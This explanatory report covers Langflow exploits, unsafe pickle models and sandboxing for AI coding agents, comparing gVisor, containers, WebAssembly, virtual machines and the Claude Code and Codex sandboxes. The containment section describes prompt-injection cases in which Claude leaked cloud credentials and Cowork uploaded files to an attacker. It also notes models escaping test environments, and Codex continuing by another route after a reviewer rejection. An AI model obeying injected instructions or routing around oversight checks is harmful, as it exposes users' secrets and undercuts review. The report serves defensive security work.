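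Administrators may have little time to act after a vulnerability is disclosed. According to Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*, researchers at Endor Labs and Sysdig saw attacks on CVE-2026-33017 within about 20 hours of the advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. The attackers then stole configuration files and databases that contained keys.

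Langflow's developers also left part of the 2025 problem in place. IBM's description of the flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), says the same web address still passed users' code to `exec` in versions up to 1.10.0. The attacker now had to log in, but Langflow's automatic login setting makes every visitor an administrator without a password. A social media post on Intruder's page says CVE-2026-9198 combines this flaw with automatic login, which would explain why an attacker without an account could use it on a default installation.

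Langflow is hard to secure because running users' Python code is one of its normal functions. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes how logged-in users can bypass the checks on such code. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* covers weak checks on MCP commands, among other problems. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that three more flaws followed on 24 August 2026. One let a user run commands through a template that Langflow evaluated, even if the administrator had disabled custom components.

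### IBM's October 2026 bulletin

On 28 October 2026, IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, announced four more flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists two with a severity score of 9.8 that can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run arbitrary code. A third flaw, CVE-2026-110193, lets a user with few privileges make Langflow's built-in AI assistant write a component that runs commands on the server.

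All four affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Langflow's developers released 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, 22 October, but only 1.13.0 contains the fixes. An administrator who chose the smaller update would still be vulnerable. Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default.

On 30 October, CISA's catalogue contained six older Langflow flaws but neither of the two critical new ones. According to *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026), there were no known reports of attacks through the new flaws by 3 November. However, Metasploit, a widely used collection of tools for testing attacks, already had a module for CVE-2026-93680. The module connects to a Langflow server without a login and lists the tools the server offers through MCP. It doesn't run code, but attackers could use it to find servers worth attacking.

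The module's author tested it with automatic login switched on. IBM doesn't explain in its bulletin whether switching automatic login off protects a server, so administrators can't rely on that instead of installing the update.

### Why few known victims is weak evidence of safety

People whose passwords have been stolen rarely know how it happened. Programs such as ollie run in the background, and a victim may have installed dozens of other things in the same month. Someone who traces the theft to a model may not tell anyone, and by then Hugging Face may have deleted the repository.

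Suppose 20 people ran Mir2k's command, and each had an independent 5% chance of finding the cause and reporting it publicly. The chance of no reports would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 victims, it would fall to 0.6%. A lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against a large outbreak but not against a small one. The real chance of each victim reporting could be well below 5%, which would make this evidence weaker.

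Searches for malicious files are incomplete too. The nullifAI models stayed online for months, and Düzgün's scan covered only what was on Hugging Face at the time. Mir2k switched its templates on the same day as the scan, and a check of the templates alone on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

The operator of a Langflow server may be unable to tell whether someone has broken in. Cornelißen advises anyone who left a vulnerable server open to the internet to treat its stored API keys as stolen and replace them, even if there is no sign of an attack.

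## How well does a sandbox contain untrusted code?

A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach, so it can limit the damage when a scanner misses malicious code or a user approves the wrong command. How much it helps depends on the software that enforces the restrictions and on what the user puts in the sandbox. Even a flawless sandbox won't protect a password if the code inside can read it and connect to the internet.

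### Six kinds of sandbox

A program uses system calls to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things such as open a file. The kernel controls the hardware and checks permissions. Most sandboxes either restrict these calls or give the program a different kernel to call. This table lists six kinds of sandbox, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Sandbox | What limits the code | What the user has to trust |
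|---|---|---|
| Filter inside Python | Checks in the interpreter that runs the code | Every check, and every function the filter permits |
| Operating-system rules | The computer's own kernel refuses some files, connections or system calls | The kernel and the rules |
| Container | The kernel shows the code a separate set of files, processes and network connections | The kernel and the container's settings |
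| gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, handles the code's system calls | gVisor and the smaller set of system calls that it makes itself |
| WebAssembly | The code has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program supplies | The WebAssembly software and those functions |
| Small virtual machine | The code has its own kernel on simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware, and the processor |

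Linux can restrict a program with seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can stop a program from opening network connections. Landlock limits a program, and any program it starts, to certain folders. On macOS, Seatbelt can restrict access to both files and the network. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and both Landlock and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI has since moved the Linux version to seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that builds a sandbox from the kernel features that containers use.

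All the containers on a computer share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let code out of any of them. A configuration mistake can also let code out. For example, if a container is allowed to send commands to Docker, a program for managing containers, code inside it can take control of the whole computer.

gVisor reduces the dependence on the shared kernel. gVisor's introduction to its security model uses the example of a program that asks for its own process number. gVisor looks up the number in a table of its own and returns it without involving the computer's kernel. For other requests, such as reading data from another program, it may have to make system calls itself, but according to gVisor (2021), it never passes the program's calls straight through. One drawback is that a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

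WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that web browsers can run. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends using it, through Pyodide, to run Python code written by a language model in the user's browser instead of on the company's server. Malicious code may still access whatever the web page can, including the user's open session, unless the developer isolates the code from the page.

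Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, runs small virtual machines with very few simulated devices, so there is less code that could contain a flaw. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to break out of the simulated hardware.

The ranking is rough, because what code can access from inside a sandbox can matter more than how the sandbox isolates it. A container with no network connection and no secrets may be safer than a virtual machine that holds a company's cloud keys.

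### Why filters inside Python keep failing

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing Python code. Its restricted interpreter checks the code before and during execution and permits only certain modules and functions. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers use the permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the computer. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-5120* rates the flaw's severity at 7.6 and lists version 1.17.0 as the fix.

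Researchers soon found another way out of the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) traces it to an incomplete check on special attributes, which Python objects use internally. The attacker needed a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. The fix for this flaw was also incomplete, according to a 2026 record (CVE-2026-4963) in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package*. An exploit for the remaining flaw is public, and according to the record, the developers did not respond to the report.

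Such filters are difficult to write in Python because its objects have many links to one another. Code can follow these links to a function that runs commands, as malicious chat templates could in llama-cpp-python. The filter has to block every such path, including any that a new version of Python or a permitted library adds. The filter also runs in the same process as the untrusted code, so code that gets past it has all of that process's permissions.

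The calculator described earlier also works inside Python but avoids this problem, because nothing it accepts can be used to reach another object. An allowlist inside the interpreter can work for a language that small, but an agent that analyses data needs much more of Python.

Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* says that the only secure way to run code from a language model is to isolate it from the local environment. It explains how to do this with Docker containers or E2B, a cloud sandbox service. The restricted interpreter may still prevent accidents, but users shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker.

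### What stronger isolation costs

gVisor slows down system calls because it has to intercept each one. gVisor (2021) reports a test with `getpid`, the system call that returns a program's process number.

| Setup | Time per call (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 62 |
| Ordinary Linux with a defence against the Meltdown processor flaw | 236 |
| gVisor with KVM, which uses the processor's virtualization features | 830 |
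| gVisor with ptrace, an older method | 6,249 |

gVisor with KVM took about 13 times as long as ordinary Linux, but only 3.5 times as long as Linux with the Meltdown defence. The ptrace result is now mainly of historical interest. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, introduced a much faster method that also works on most Linux machines without virtualization. gVisor's *Performance Guide* recommends Systrap in most cases.

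The effect on a whole program depends on how many system calls it makes. At the KVM rate of 768 nanoseconds per call, a million calls would add about 0.77 seconds, which would hardly matter in an hour of calculation but would be noticeable in a two-second task. gVisor adds no overhead to ordinary memory access once the memory is set up. The guide also reports minimal overhead in gVisor's TensorFlow test, which trains a small neural network. An agent that builds software may have a longer delay because it opens thousands of small files.

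Each virtual machine needs its own kernel and a share of memory. Amazon reports that Firecracker starts a virtual machine in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per machine, not counting the memory used by the kernel and programs inside it. Ordinary system calls inside a virtual machine go to its own kernel, so they don't need gVisor's interception.

### Why file limits need network limits

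To leak a secret, code must be able to both read it and reach the internet. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access because each limit protects the other. Without a file limit, code that has no network access could add an attacker's commands to a startup file, and another program might then run them outside the sandbox with network access.

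Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the researcher had hidden an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for prompt injection would probably not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address.

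A sandbox that restricts network connections to approved addresses can still leak data through one of those addresses. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher put hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in a file that Cowork could read. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the same folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was an approved destination. Anthropic's fix also rejects any access key that doesn't belong to that virtual machine.

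Anthropic concludes that approving a network address means approving everything a program can do there. It reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have been dependable, but that its own network filter failed. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that developers should examine their own additions to a sandbox especially carefully. In 2026, laboratories disclosed that models had reached real systems from misconfigured test environments.

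### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI both use operating-system rules to restrict coding agents on a developer's computer. This table compares Anthropic's manual for the Claude Code sandbox, as of October 2026, with two OpenAI documents, *Agent approvals & security* and an account of Codex on Windows.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
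| Where commands can write | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | The whole disk, unless the user blocks part of it | Almost the whole disk |
| Network access at the start | No approved addresses | Off |
| Windows | Only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Built in |

These limits also apply to programs that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that git, package managers and test programs all inherit them. This matters for commands such as `pytest`, which can run any code in the project. A permission rule checks only the command's text, but the kernel checks each action of the running program.

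Both products also make some files in the project folder read-only, including git settings and the agent's own configuration, which helps prevent attacks like those on Copilot and Cursor.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with all the user's permissions. Users can isolate all of these together by running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. They also need to check that the sandbox has started, because by default Claude Code runs commands without it if a required program is missing. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.

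In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that the sandbox's first prototype used environment variables to send web traffic to a dead address. Git and most package installers followed those variables, but a malicious program could ignore them and open its own connection. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing connections from that account. Setting this up requires administrator approval.

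### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Codex would normally have asked the user about the other 720, but a second language model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections, Codex found another way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

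Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer. The sandbox was already in place, so the reduction comes from the reviewer. The reviewer rejected 99.3% of the actions in artificial prompt-injection tests, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Neither company's figure measures safety. A sandbox with looser limits would also cause fewer prompts, and nobody counted how many attacks each sandbox stopped. But convenience affects safety, because users who are interrupted too often look for ways around the sandbox. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, and such a command can run almost any program.

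### Converting an unknown pickle model

Suppose a user needs the weights from a stranger's pickle file and wants to store them as safetensors. The conversion may run malicious code, so the user does it in a virtual machine that contains nothing valuable.

1. The user creates a new virtual machine and installs PyTorch and safetensors, along with any library the model needs. The model file isn't there yet.
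2. The user disconnects the machine from the network and checks that it holds no passwords, keys or personal folders.
3. The user downloads the model on another computer without loading it, then copies it into the machine.
4. The machine loads the file and writes the weights to a new one.
5. The user copies out only the new safetensors file, then deletes the machine.

For a file that contains a simple table of weights, step 4 needs only a few lines:

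```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("model.bin", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors")
```

If the restricted loader rejects the file, the user can set `weights_only` to `False` inside the isolated machine. This would be reckless on an ordinary computer, but the isolated machine holds nothing for malicious code to steal. Isolation also helps when the restricted loader accepts the file, because a flaw such as CVE-2026-24747 could still let the file run code.

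The order of the steps matters because installing software requires a network connection. Codex's cloud version similarly installs packages while the network is on, then removes any secrets and, by default, turns the network off before the agent starts.

By step 5, malicious code could also have replaced the new file with a link to a different file on the user's computer. Anthropic had to guard against such links in Cowork's shared folders. The user should copy only an ordinary file of about the expected size, open it with an up-to-date safetensors loader, and compare the tensor names and shapes with the model's published design.

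An attacker would still have a few options:

- The malicious code controls the conversion, so it can change the weights. The resulting model might work normally in most cases but give wrong or harmful answers to certain inputs. No check of names and shapes would reveal this.
- It can put text in the file's `__metadata__` entry that a careless library might act on, as FlexTok did. Users who don't need the entry should remove it.
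- It can fill the disk or run forever. Limits on time, memory and disk space prevent this from affecting other work.
- It can try to break out through a flaw in the virtual machine software. This is much harder than running a command from a pickle file, but nobody can rule it out.

The code can't send anything to the attacker while it runs. It could hide the machine's data in the weights, where the attacker could read it if the user published them, but the machine holds no secrets.

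This procedure is safe only if the user copies nothing else from the repository. Copying out the publisher's Python files or chat template would bring back their risks. The user should get the model's code from a well-known library instead.

### Giving an agent a shell

A coding agent can't work in an empty, disconnected machine, because it needs the project and usually some network access. Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug, install a package and upload the result to the company's git server. The sandbox might have these limits:

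| Resource | What the agent's commands can use |
|---|---|
| Files to change | The project folder, except for git settings, editor settings and the agent's own configuration |
| Files to read | The project folder and installed programs, but not the rest of the home folder |
| Network | The package index and the company's git server |
| Key | A key for this repository that expires after an hour |

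By default, Claude Code lets commands read the whole disk. The second row requires changing that default, which Anthropic's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting does.

The sandbox sends each network connection through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the address against the approved list. Companies can set different rules for different addresses. *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI's own policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval for unfamiliar ones.

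The proxy can also keep the real key out of the sandbox. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved addresses. For git, the proxy in Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code checks that the agent is uploading to the right branch before adding the real key.

Suppose a prompt injection in a bug report makes the agent run a malicious script. The script can't read the developer's other keys, contact the attacker's server directly or change a startup file in the home folder. If it copies the agent's key, it gets only the placeholder. Even if the real key leaked, it would work for at most an hour. If the theft happened at a random time, the key would work for half an hour on average, compared with six months for a key that lasts a year.

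The attacker could still do several kinds of harm:

- The script can delete or change anything in the project folder that isn't read-only. The developer needs a copy somewhere the agent can't reach.
- It can add malicious code to the project. If the developer later runs the tests outside the sandbox, or a colleague downloads the changes, that code runs with their permissions.
- It can leak the project's source code through an approved address, for example by publishing it in a package if the package index accepts uploads with the attacker's key.
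- It can misuse the developer's key without seeing it, since the proxy adds the key to any request that meets its rules.
- It may be able to get around the list of addresses. By default, Claude Code's proxy trusts the host name that a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that some programs could use this to reach other addresses.
- It can try to exploit a flaw in the kernel, which the sandbox shares with the rest of the computer.

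Planted code is probably the hardest of these to prevent, because writing code is the agent's job. The sandbox can't block malicious changes without also blocking useful ones, so someone has to review the changes before they leave it. Running the tests inside the sandbox also helps, at least until that review is complete.

A virtual machine would protect better against kernel flaws, but it would not protect against planted code or uploads to an approved address. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines for code that agents write, and separate environments for users who must not share data. For a developer working alone, removing unnecessary addresses from the approved list may reduce the risk more than switching to a virtual machine with the same permissions.
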